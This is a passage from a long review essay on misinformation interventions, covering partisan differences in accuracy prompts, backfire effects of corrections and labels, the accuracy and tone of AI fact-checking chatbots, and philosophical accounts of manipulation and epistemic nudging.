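Most of the results so far are averages, which can hide whether an intervention helps only one political side. Studies that Pennycook and Rand cite found that American conservatives share more false news than liberals on Twitter and Facebook. In 2022, a group of psychologists argued that accuracy prompts fail with Republicans, which would make the prompts much less useful.

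### Inattention or loyalty

Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues think the problem is inattention, and that a headline's appeal to someone's party is just another distraction. They therefore expect prompts to work for both Republicans and Democrats, as long as people doubt the false headlines.

The psychologists Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues give partisan loyalty a larger role. They argue that people share misinformation when partisan motives, such as wanting approval from their own side, outweigh the wish to be accurate. In the earlier formula, loyalty could weaken a reminder by lowering w, the weight a person gives to accuracy. It could also raise g, the other reasons to share, until a reminder no longer changes the decision. If so, changing people's motives should work better than reminding them about accuracy.

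Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. Americans judged the accuracy of 16 political headlines, half of them false, and some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Unpaid liberals got 10.93 right on average and unpaid conservatives 9.26. Payment raised the conservatives' score to 10.12, which the researchers describe as closing 52% of the gap. Payment didn't give participants any new knowledge, so some of the conservatives' errors must have come from a lack of motivation.

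But the 52% figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals, and payment helped liberals too. The reported effect sizes imply that paid liberals scored about 11.4, so paying both sides would close only about a fifth of the gap. Payment worked mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. It had no significant effect on belief in false headlines and only a small effect on sharing discernment (0.10 standard deviations). The experiments are good evidence that motivation affects belief, but they provide less evidence about the sharing of false news, which is what accuracy prompts mainly reduce.

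Calianos, Byles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment*, tested both explanations in one experiment. They varied how hostile participants felt towards the other party and, separately, whether participants saw an accuracy reminder. Changing hostility had no measurable effect on what people said they would share. The reminder improved discernment among people who said they shared political content. This favours the inattention account, although a brief experiment may barely alter a loyalty held for decades.

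### What the rival teams found together

In a 2022 letter to *Psychological Science*, van der Linden's group objected that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans, according to Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*. The two camps then agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing theories work together on studies that test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

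Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, report a "multiverse meta-analysis" of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. An ordinary meta-analysis combines studies in one way, but analysts could reasonably divide people by party, by ideology or by how they voted, leave out different participants, or include different kinds of prompt. A multiverse analysis runs many combinations of these choices, 70 in this case, to see whether the conclusion depends on any of them.

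Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. Fleischman reports that sharing of false headlines fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. "Little to no effect" was therefore too strong as a general description of the results for Republicans, though the low end of their range is close to it.

The teams disagreed about which analyses should decide whether the parties differ, and they never agreed on an answer. Van der Linden's team treated the prompt that asks people to rate a single headline as the critical test, and that prompt worked significantly better for Democrats. The other team counted all 70 analyses, and the difference was significant in half of them. Whether it was significant depended on the type of prompt, the measure of politics and the rules for excluding participants.

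Half is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but the 70 analyses reuse the same participants, so a single fluke in the data could appear in dozens of them. The unanimous result for Republicans likewise comes from one large body of evidence analyzed in 70 ways, so it shouldn't be counted as 70 separate confirmations.

Nearly 28,000 participants may still be too few to settle the matter, because a difference between two groups is much harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose the average effect has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of s. If half the participants belong to each party, the effect within each party has a standard error of √2 × s, and the difference between the parties has one of

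√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s.

If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from chance, so detecting it equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

The 2022 meta-analysis by Pennycook and Rand, which probably covers most of the same experiments, shows how much the answer depends on who takes part. The table compares the prompt's effect on Republicans' discernment with its effect on everyone else's. A negative number means it helped Republicans less. For scale, the average effect in the more representative samples was 0.030.

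| How the researchers identified Republicans | More representative samples | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the Republican Party | −0.007 (p = 0.16) | −0.022 (p = 0.002) |
| Republican, leaving out independents | −0.005 (p = 0.39) | −0.022 (p = 0.01) |
| Voted for Trump in 2016 | −0.001 (p = 0.93) | −0.027 (p = 0.006) |

Even on Mechanical Turk, the prompts improved Republicans' discernment by 0.032 to 0.037. Pennycook and Rand give more weight to the representative samples because Republicans on Mechanical Turk are unusual. Without a prompt, Republicans in the representative samples were significantly less discerning than other participants, but those on Mechanical Turk were not. Favoring the representative samples is sensible, but it doesn't show that the parties respond equally. The figures in the first row imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.017 to +0.003,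 so the benefit for Republicans could be little more than half the benefit for everyone else.

Pennycook and Rand also reanalysed the earlier Twitter experiment that sent accuracy messages to people who had shared links to far-right sites. They found no sign that the messages worked less well on more conservative users. But nearly everyone in the experiment was conservative, so the analysis compares degrees of conservatism rather than parties.

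### How a gap could arise without different psychology

Republicans and Democrats could respond to a reminder in the same way and still show different effects. One reason is that they may start from different rates of sharing. If a reminder cuts everyone's sharing of false headlines by 10%, the rate falls by 4 percentage points in a group that would have shared 40% of them, but by 2 points in a group that would have shared 20%.

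Pennycook and Rand found that accuracy prompts improved discernment more for headlines that favoured the participant's own party, probably because people were already more willing to share those. This is some evidence against the view that party loyalty drives what people share, since partisan motives should be strongest for these headlines.

The parties also differ in which false claims they believe. In a survey described in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 75% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans rejected the claim that approved COVID-19 vaccines can cause infertility. If one in ten of the people who reject this claim would share it through inattention, and a reminder stopped all of them, it would keep 7.5% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans from sharing it, even though people who reject the claim responded identically in both parties.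 The gap could be much wider for the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, which 84% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans rejected.

Researchers therefore influence the result when they choose the headlines. Prompts will seem to fail with Republicans if Republicans find the false headlines believable, and the difference between the parties could disappear if nobody believes them. Pennycook and Rand recommend asking a separate group of similar people how believable each headline is. Supporters of the loyalty account can reply that partisan motives helped produce those beliefs. That may be true, but in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, payment changed belief in true headlines much more clearly than in false ones.

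Conservatives don't seem to be much less open to evidence in general, either. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about this for *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in two large studies, conservatives and people with extreme views were less likely to update their beliefs in response to new evidence, but the effects were very small.

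### Using party loyalty, and evidence from other countries

If party loyalty is the obstacle, an intervention could try to use it. *The Misleading count* (Pretus, Javeed and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,709 Americans and 804 British people. Participants saw false posts that appeared to come from leaders of their own party. Some posts showed how many users had tagged them as misleading, next to the number of likes. The number of people likely to share a post fell by about 25% when the tags came from fellow supporters of the party, and by 12% when they came from users in general. Asking on the post whether it was accurate reduced the number by 5%, which could be chance.

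This comparison may understate the effect of the accuracy question. Every participant saw posts with and without the question, and seeing it on one post can make people think about accuracy when they read the next. The question may therefore have reduced sharing of the comparison posts too. All the posts were false, so the experiments also can't show whether either intervention improves discernment.

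Pretus and colleagues had expected the count to work equally well on both sides, but Democrats generally responded more than Republicans, and Labour voters more than Conservatives. Party gaps therefore also occur outside the United States and with interventions other than accuracy prompts. In Britain, tags from a person's own party showed no advantage, which the researchers attribute to the country's less polarised politics.

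Other research outside the United States has tested information instead of reminders. *Would I lie to you* found that fact-checks reduced belief in false statements by British politicians, and that people's reactions differed more by party than by their side on Brexit. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* reports that prebunking increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud in Brazil, where it seemed to work better than information from credible sources. Among American Republicans, information from credible sources worked better. The share who believed Joe Biden rightfully won in 2020 was 33% in the control group, 39% after prebunking and 44% after information from credible sources.

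### AI conversations about election fraud

Claims about stolen elections are a hard test for AI because they are closely tied to party. In an April 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, solid majorities of Republicans still said election fraud was widespread (Reuters, 2026).

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. Participants explained their views, and an AI summarised each person's views as a specific claim. Some then talked to a version of GPT-4 that tried to rebut the claim, and others to a version that also tailored its arguments to their values. In one comparison group, the AI told people that their claim was false but had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning. The second experiment added a group that debated whether cats or dogs make better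 companions.

The table gives the main results from the *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*. Both beliefs are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Belief that fraud changed the 2020 result | Confidence in own claim |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Tailored rebuttal, compared with contradiction alone | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Rebuttal fitted to values, compared with contradiction alone | −2.4 (could be chance) | −2.2 (could be chance) |
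| **Second experiment** | | |
| Tailored rebuttal, compared with cats and dogs | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Contradiction alone, compared with cats and dogs | −2.3 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |

The tailored rebuttal worked, but its effects were at most about a third as large as the 12-to-17-point drops in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Evidence clearly lowered people's confidence in their own claims. In the second experiment, however, the rebuttal's effect on the broader belief about 2020 was not clearly different from that of contradiction alone. Neither experiment detected a change in whether people expected a fair count in 2024.

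More people dropped out of the rebuttal than the contradiction (15% versus 7% in the first experiment's chat version). The broader belief still fell by 3.7 and 2.9 points when everyone who dropped out is counted as unchanged, so dropout doesn't explain the result.

Strong believers were apparently about as open to persuasion as anyone else in the study. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest believers changed the most, which would be surprising if partisan identity made beliefs resistant to facts, but the supplementary analysis is less clear. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so strong believers would probably have shown larger falls even without the AI. A fair test compares them with equally strong believers who didn't get the rebuttal. When Hopkins and colleagues did this, they concluded that the AI's effect did not depend on how strongly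 people believed at the start. In the first experiment, the rebuttal lowered the broader belief by 4.2 points among "die-hards" and 3.3 among the rest, a gap too small to mean much.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* was more pessimistic, finding that most people ended with much the same views they started with. The average fall of about four points could still come from a minority who changed their minds substantially. More information might help, since *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information produced a substantial and lasting rise in Republicans' confidence in elections.

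### Whether the parties trust AI differently

There is little direct evidence on whether Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust an AI that corrects them, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Right-leaning raters on X barely prefer AI notes to human ones, but more Republicans than Democrats ask Grok to check posts.

Trust in AI may matter less when an AI talks with people than when it labels content. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still reduced these beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human. People can judge the evidence in a conversation for themselves, whoever they think is presenting it, but with a label that reads only "false", they have to decide whether to trust its source.

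## When they backfire

An intervention backfires when it leaves people worse off than if nobody had intervened. Researchers and journalists use the word "backfire" for at least four effects. A correction can strengthen the false belief it targets, or make people doubt true claims as well. Flags on some posts can make the unflagged ones look more credible, and an AI can give a wrong or vague answer that people believe. Strengthening false beliefs is the most famous effect and has the weakest evidence. The others do happen, although most are small. Better AI would mainly reduce the harm from wrong answers.

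### Corrections that strengthen the false belief

The evidence begins with four experiments in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Participants read a mock news article containing a politician's misleading claim, and some versions also corrected it. The corrections often failed to change the minds of people whose politics the claim suited, and a few seemed to strengthen their belief in it. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who read the correction.

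Larger studies suggest that this result isn't typical. If it were, context notes and flags would do the most harm to the people who most need them. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported early results from Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who had shown 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. Only one topic, again Iraq's weapons, produced a backfire, and even that depended on the correction's wording. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) reported the full project, which tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that backfired.

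The researchers deliberately chose polarised issues. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, the corrections neither clearly helped nor clearly backfired.

Researchers have reported this kind of backfire only in subgroups of participants, and the subgroups differ from study to study. Chance could easily produce that pattern. If a correction had no effect, a researcher who checked ten independent subgroups would have about a 22% chance of finding a significant backfire in at least one.

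The current view is that such backfires are uncommon. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) agree in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, and their experiments add some evidence from AI. Chatbots lowered people's trust in false headlines about equally well whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. Platforms therefore have little reason to withhold accurate corrections for fear of strengthening false beliefs.

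### Doubt that spreads to true claims

There is better evidence that messages about misinformation can make people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On a mock Facebook page, the treated groups saw two posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news about misinformation. Each type came in a standard version and a version meant to spread less doubt. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

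The table shows the American results, as changes on the study's accuracy scale relative to a control group.

| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stress who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | Improved |
| Fact-checks that stress the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change | Improved |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change | No clear change |
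| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 | No clear change |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | No clear change |
| News about misinformation that puts the problem in context | −0.27 | −0.13 | No clear change |

In Poland, four of the six messages lowered belief in true claims, by 0.13 to 0.16. None clearly improved discernment there, and news about misinformation without context made it worse. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, no message had a detectable effect.

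Hoes and colleagues conclude that the interventions generally reduce belief in true information, but tips for spotting fake news didn't clearly do so in either the United States or Poland. They were the only message of which this was true, even though the researchers had expected them to spread more doubt than tips for spotting bias. The researchers' redesigned messages did no better than the standard ones overall, perhaps because the changes were subtle. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the changes.

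Even an intervention that improves discernment can do more harm than good if most of what people read is true. Take the American fact-checks that stressed who made the claim. The gain on false claims and the loss on true ones balance when the share of false claims is

0.106 / (0.106 + 0.352) ≈ 23%.

Most feeds contain a much smaller share of false claims than that, so these fact-checks would make people's ratings less accurate overall if the doubt spread to everything they read. It probably doesn't spread that far or last long. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared.

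The wording of a message may also determine how much doubt it spreads. In *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk to test a "shove", their term for a blunt appeal to users' sense of responsibility. It told people they had the power to make a difference and should call out fake news as "FAKE". In two of the experiments, participants saw 12 harmless viral posts, such as a Peanuts cartoon, along with three false posts and one true one.

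| Change in willingness to share, on a six-point scale | False posts | True post | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove, second experiment (2,481 people) | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Shove, third experiment (4,900 people) | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

The shove reduced sharing of the true post about as much as sharing of the false ones, so it mostly seems to have made people reluctant to share news. The result for true news is weaker than it looks, though, because it comes from a single post about Southwest Airlines and vaccine rules. In the third experiment, an accuracy prompt had no clear effect on any kind of post. A placebo article on an unrelated topic also reduced sharing of the harmless posts in that experiment, so the shove's message may not explain all of the drop in sharing those posts.

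Prebunking seems to avoid this problem. In the 33 experiments that Simchon and colleagues reanalysed, both games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias. If discernment (d′) rises while response bias (c) stays the same, people must be accepting more true items as well as fewer false ones. For example, someone who accepts 60% of true items and 30% of false ones would accept about 64% and 27% after a gain of 0.2 in d′.

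The difference may be because prebunking teaches people to recognise particular techniques, such as emotional manipulation, whereas a general warning gives them nothing specific to look for. This would not explain why some fact-checks spread doubt, though. A harmless average effect also doesn't rule out harm from individual prebunking messages. If an AI writes thousands of different warnings, they would need to be tested on true items too, because even an accurate warning can make people doubt the next true story.

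### Unflagged posts that look more credible

A platform can rarely check everything. If it flags some false posts, users may assume that the unflagged ones have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show that a perfectly rational reader would make this inference. Suppose that a proportion t of posts is true, and that the platform flags a proportion k of the false ones and never flags a true one by mistake. Then

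chance that an unflagged post is true = t / [t + (1 − t) × (1 − k)].

If a platform flags some of the false posts in a feed, an unflagged post is more likely to be true than a post picked at random from the whole feed. In one experiment, half of the 32 headlines were true, and the researchers stamped "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false ones. That left 16 true and 4 false headlines without a stamp, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for the full set.

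The 1,568 participants behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Stamps cut willingness to share the false headlines that carried them from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share the unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. Willingness to share true headlines also rose, from 40.9% to 44.5%, which is a benefit. Across all the false headlines, average willingness to share fell to about 21%, so the stamps did much more good than harm.

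With less coverage, stamps could increase the total sharing of false headlines. If the two effects on false headlines stayed the same size, stamps would have to cover at least 32% of false headlines to reduce that total. The effects would probably change, though, because people should infer less from a missing flag when flags are rare. If a platform flagged only 5% of false posts in a feed that was half true, the formula would give an unflagged post a 51% chance of being true.

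But people don't always know how much a platform checks. In an earlier experiment with 5,271 people, the researchers put a small "Disputed" flag on half the false headlines and didn't say how many they had checked. Of the participants they asked afterwards, 21.5% thought somebody had verified the unflagged headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating of unflagged false headlines rose by only 0.009, while the rating of flagged ones fell by 0.033.

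Labelling true posts as well solves the problem, at least in theory. Pennycook and colleagues also tried stamping "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines, which left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline again had a 50% chance of being true. Participants were no longer more willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps, and were in fact slightly less willing. AI could make this remedy practical because it can check far more true posts than human fact-checkers, but X currently bars its AI writers from confirming true posts.

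Labels that disclose AI-generated images have a similar problem. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 Americans and Europeans to judge true and false posts, some with real photographs and some with AI-generated pictures. Labeling the AI pictures made people better at rejecting false claims shown with them. But it also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, discernment (d′) fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41.

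Participants apparently took "AI-generated" to mean "false", although the label describes how the picture was made, not whether the claim is true. More accurate labelling can't correct that misunderstanding. The effect on true claims may be smaller in practice, because the researchers created the true posts by rewriting the captions of false ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labelling content made it seem less accurate, but found no increase in general distrust.

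### Wrong and uncertain answers

Harm from AI mistakes is the kind of backfire that depends most on the technology. DeVerna and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on it in March 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5. That model is now very old, and it couldn't search the web. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and some could click to reveal it.

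ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only 3 true, called 4 false, and was unsure about 13. It was right 84% of the time if we ignore the unsure answers, but only 52% of the time if we count them as wrong, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does.

A company could therefore advertise either figure for the same model. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) found the same problem in a comparison of nine search and AI systems. The systems were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but the language models gave uncertain answers much more often.

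On average, ChatGPT's answers didn't help. Among people who saw all of them, discernment of belief was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9. Sharing discernment barely changed. The average hides several effects that depended on what ChatGPT said:

- Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 12.8 points.
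- Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8.
- Willingness to share true headlines that it correctly called true rose by 11.1 points.

These estimates rest on four, two and three headlines respectively, so they could reflect something unusual about those stories.

Fact-checks written by a person worked much better than the AI ones, raising belief discernment by 18.1 points and sharing discernment by 9.0. But the human fact-checks gave the right verdict on every headline and included information about the publisher's reputation, so this doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI. The comparison mostly shows the value of correct and definite answers. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human results a year later, so they didn't randomly assign people between human and AI fact-checks.

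#### What happens when people choose

Some people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline if they chose to see the answer than if they chose not to. This doesn't show that correct fact-checks made people more likely to believe false headlines, because people chose which answers to see.

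A more likely explanation is self-selection, meaning the people and headlines in the two groups differed before anyone clicked. Suppose people mostly click on headlines they already find believable, so that without a fact-check, 60% of those who click would believe the headline, compared with 25% of those who don't. If reading the fact-check lowers the 60% to 50%, those who clicked are still 25 points more likely to believe the headline, even though the fact-check reduced their belief by 10 points.

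To avoid this problem, researchers can compare everyone who had the choice with the control group, since participants were assigned to the two groups at random. Belief discernment differed by only 0.3 points between them. So the option didn't help on average in this experiment, but there is no good evidence that it did harm. About half the participants opened nearly all the answers and the other half opened few, so a platform that offers optional checks may not reach many of its users.

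#### A repeat with a newer model

He and colleagues ran the closest repeat with a recent model. Their two chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Both could use fact-checking sites, but one was otherwise limited to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the experiment, the chatbot and whether the headline was true.

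The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right one did good. A chatbot that always gave a definite verdict would therefore help with true headlines on average if it were right more than about half the time. GPT-5.1 was well above that threshold, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 gave more wrong verdicts on true headlines than right ones. Better accuracy therefore removes most of the harm that DeVerna and colleagues found from wrong verdicts, and lets AI checks raise trust in true news.

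Two features of the experiments make the results look better than they might be elsewhere. All the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from fact-checking articles, and the chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites if possible, so they could often look up the answer. People also rated the same headlines before and after using a chatbot, and no comparison group rated them twice without one. Some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

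A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but it doesn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain. People asked Grok and Perplexity for roughly 1.6 million checks in eight months of 2025. At a 10% error rate, more than 150,000 of the answers would have been wrong. Each remaining error could also do more damage if users trust AI more as it improves, though these experiments didn't test that.

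#### How confident an answer should sound

The two sets of experiments had conflicting results for uncertain answers. Belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about them, but trust in them fell when the GPT-5.1 chatbots called them unverifiable. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often began with phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers could take as a weak yes, while "unverifiable" sounds more like a weak no. The difference could also be chance, because ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines in the earlier experiment.

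Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested the effects of tone and detail on 304 Americans. Participants rated factual claims and opinions on a 0-to-100 scale, read an AI's answer, and rated them again. The answers contained either one fact and one source or several of each, and their tone was hedged (with phrases such as "I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic (with words such as "undoubtedly").

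| Tone of the answer | Average movement towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points |

Extra detail added roughly 4 points and made people more likely to switch sides. A neutral tone also made switching more likely than a hedged one did, but an emphatic tone had no clear effect on switching. The AI's answers to factual questions were always right, and participants' accuracy on these questions rose from 63% to 80%. The figures may slightly overstate the AI's influence, because the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half the factual questions right, and people who ignored the AI were more likely to score that low.

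In 19% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position. This apparent backfire rate falls to 12% after accounting for people who had misunderstood which side the AI was on, and small random movements of the slider could explain some of the rest. People moved away more often after a hedged answer (23%) than after a neutral one (18%), so unnecessary hedging can make a correct answer less effective.

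Hedging is still useful when the answer may be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites research in which AI systems that expressed uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on them. The two findings are consistent if people follow hedged answers less, whether those answers are right or wrong. An AI should therefore hedge more often when it is more likely to be wrong, and say plainly what it couldn't find. A model that hedges on 13 of 20 true headlines, as ChatGPT 3.5 did, gives people little help in deciding which to believe.

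A friendly chatbot can mislead people as much as a confident one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with a warm chatbot more often specifically when it was wrong. Although 87% used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment, some relied on the same chatbot to check its own answers.

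## When help becomes manipulation

An intervention can make people's beliefs more accurate and still treat them badly. Suppose a platform discovers that some users accept corrections only when they feel ashamed, so its AI shames them before showing a fact-check. The fact-check may be correct and the users better informed, but most people would object to the method. Defenders of light-touch interventions often point out that users remain free to believe and share what they like. That rules out force but not manipulation, because a manipulator also leaves people's options open and influences how they choose between them.

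In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction works for a chatbot that lies, but it is less helpful for a truthful prompt that appears just when the user is easiest to influence.

### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several, and three matter most here.

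One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict version of this view would cover subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, but it leaves out most everyday manipulation, because someone being guilt-tripped can still think. A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence, includes too much. Graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview both work partly on feelings, and few people would call either manipulative. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes a person reason worse, but they then have to explain what good reasoning is.

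Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition suits technology that tracks its users. The usual objection is that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative but obvious. Others reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that intention either.

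Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both tricks and pressure, and it fits more of the examples than the other two, but it doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common. It also requires judging whether someone is exploiting a weakness or compensating for it. Accuracy prompts, for instance, are meant to correct inattention, which is a weakness.

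Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as manipulation. In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of standards that the manipulator accepts. Someone who sincerely believes a false rumour and argues for it is therefore not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard, so giving people bad reasons can be manipulative even if the speaker thinks the reasons are good. The choice matters a lot for misinformation because both sides usually think they are right.

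### Influence that nobody intends

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator who wants something. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that this assumption often fails online. In Graff's example, Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, then sees an advert and buys concert tickets. A learning algorithm showed her the photographs and then the advert because that sequence had made similar users click.

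It is hard to find anyone who intended this effect. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and companies control their public statements too tightly for outsiders to infer much from them. Perhaps no single employee foresaw the effect. The algorithm might have intentions, but that idea is too controversial to support a complaint.

A tool meant to help could have the same problem. Suppose a company trains a system to show accuracy prompts when they work best, and the system learns that they work best on people who are lonely or exhausted. The company would then be exploiting these people without anyone there having decided to.

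Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff discusses, try to solve this by asking what explains the behaviour instead of what anyone intended. On their account, an influence can be manipulative only if it happens partly because of the effect it tends to have on people. If Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she happens to feel low, he isn't manipulating her, since he would have sent the same message anyway. But the algorithm arranged her feed as it did because such feeds produce clicks. Graff replies that people usually can't explain the output of a complex learning system. This objection seems too strong, because a company knows what it trained the system to maximise, even if it can't explain a particular choice.

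Graff instead treats harmful online influence as a kind of negligence. The influence is wrong, at least to some extent, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained. Autonomy here means being able to act on good reasons and make choices that fit one's wider commitments. Critics object that people are often irrational even when no algorithm influences them. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a company can wrong people by increasing a risk. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos has wronged them even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer.

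This view is useful for AI tools because it doesn't require proving what anyone was thinking. But almost any influence carries some risk to autonomy, and Graff doesn't offer a clear test for when the risk is too high.

### Whether a nudge can give people knowledge

An epistemic nudge is meant to influence what people believe rather than what they do. The simplest defence of such nudges is that they can leave people with true beliefs. Critics reply that a true belief isn't worth much if the person holds it for a bad reason.

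The philosopher Thomas Grundmann tries to answer them. In an example from Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, a popular party leader called John has committed murder, and his loyal supporters ignore overwhelming evidence of his guilt. Alicia, who works for the court, releases unflattering photographs and presents the trial in a way that makes him look suspicious. One supporter, Mia, begins to dislike John and concludes that he is guilty. Grundmann argues that Mia can know this, even though her bias produced the belief. The argument has three premises:

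1. Knowledge is a true belief formed by a method that could not easily have produced a false one.
2. The method includes the person doing the nudging, not only the bias inside the believer's head.
3. Alicia knows the facts, wants people to believe the truth, and nudges them effectively and consistently, so her method could not easily have misled Mia.

The second premise needs the most defence. Grundmann imagines a man who reads the same clock at exactly 8:15 every morning. On even days the clock works, and on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15. The man gets the time right every day, but in Grundmann's view he knows it only on even days. Nothing in the man's head differs between the days, so the difference must lie in the clock. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares this intuition, and presents the conclusion as conditional on the premises. The argument leaves open whether anyone should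 nudge people in this way.

Even if Grundmann is right, present chatbots would struggle to qualify. The GPT-5.1 chatbots that He and colleagues tested still got some headlines wrong, so they could easily have misled people. Grundmann sets a lower standard for justified belief, requiring only a generally reliable method, and a chatbot might meet it.

#### Whether nudges are reasons

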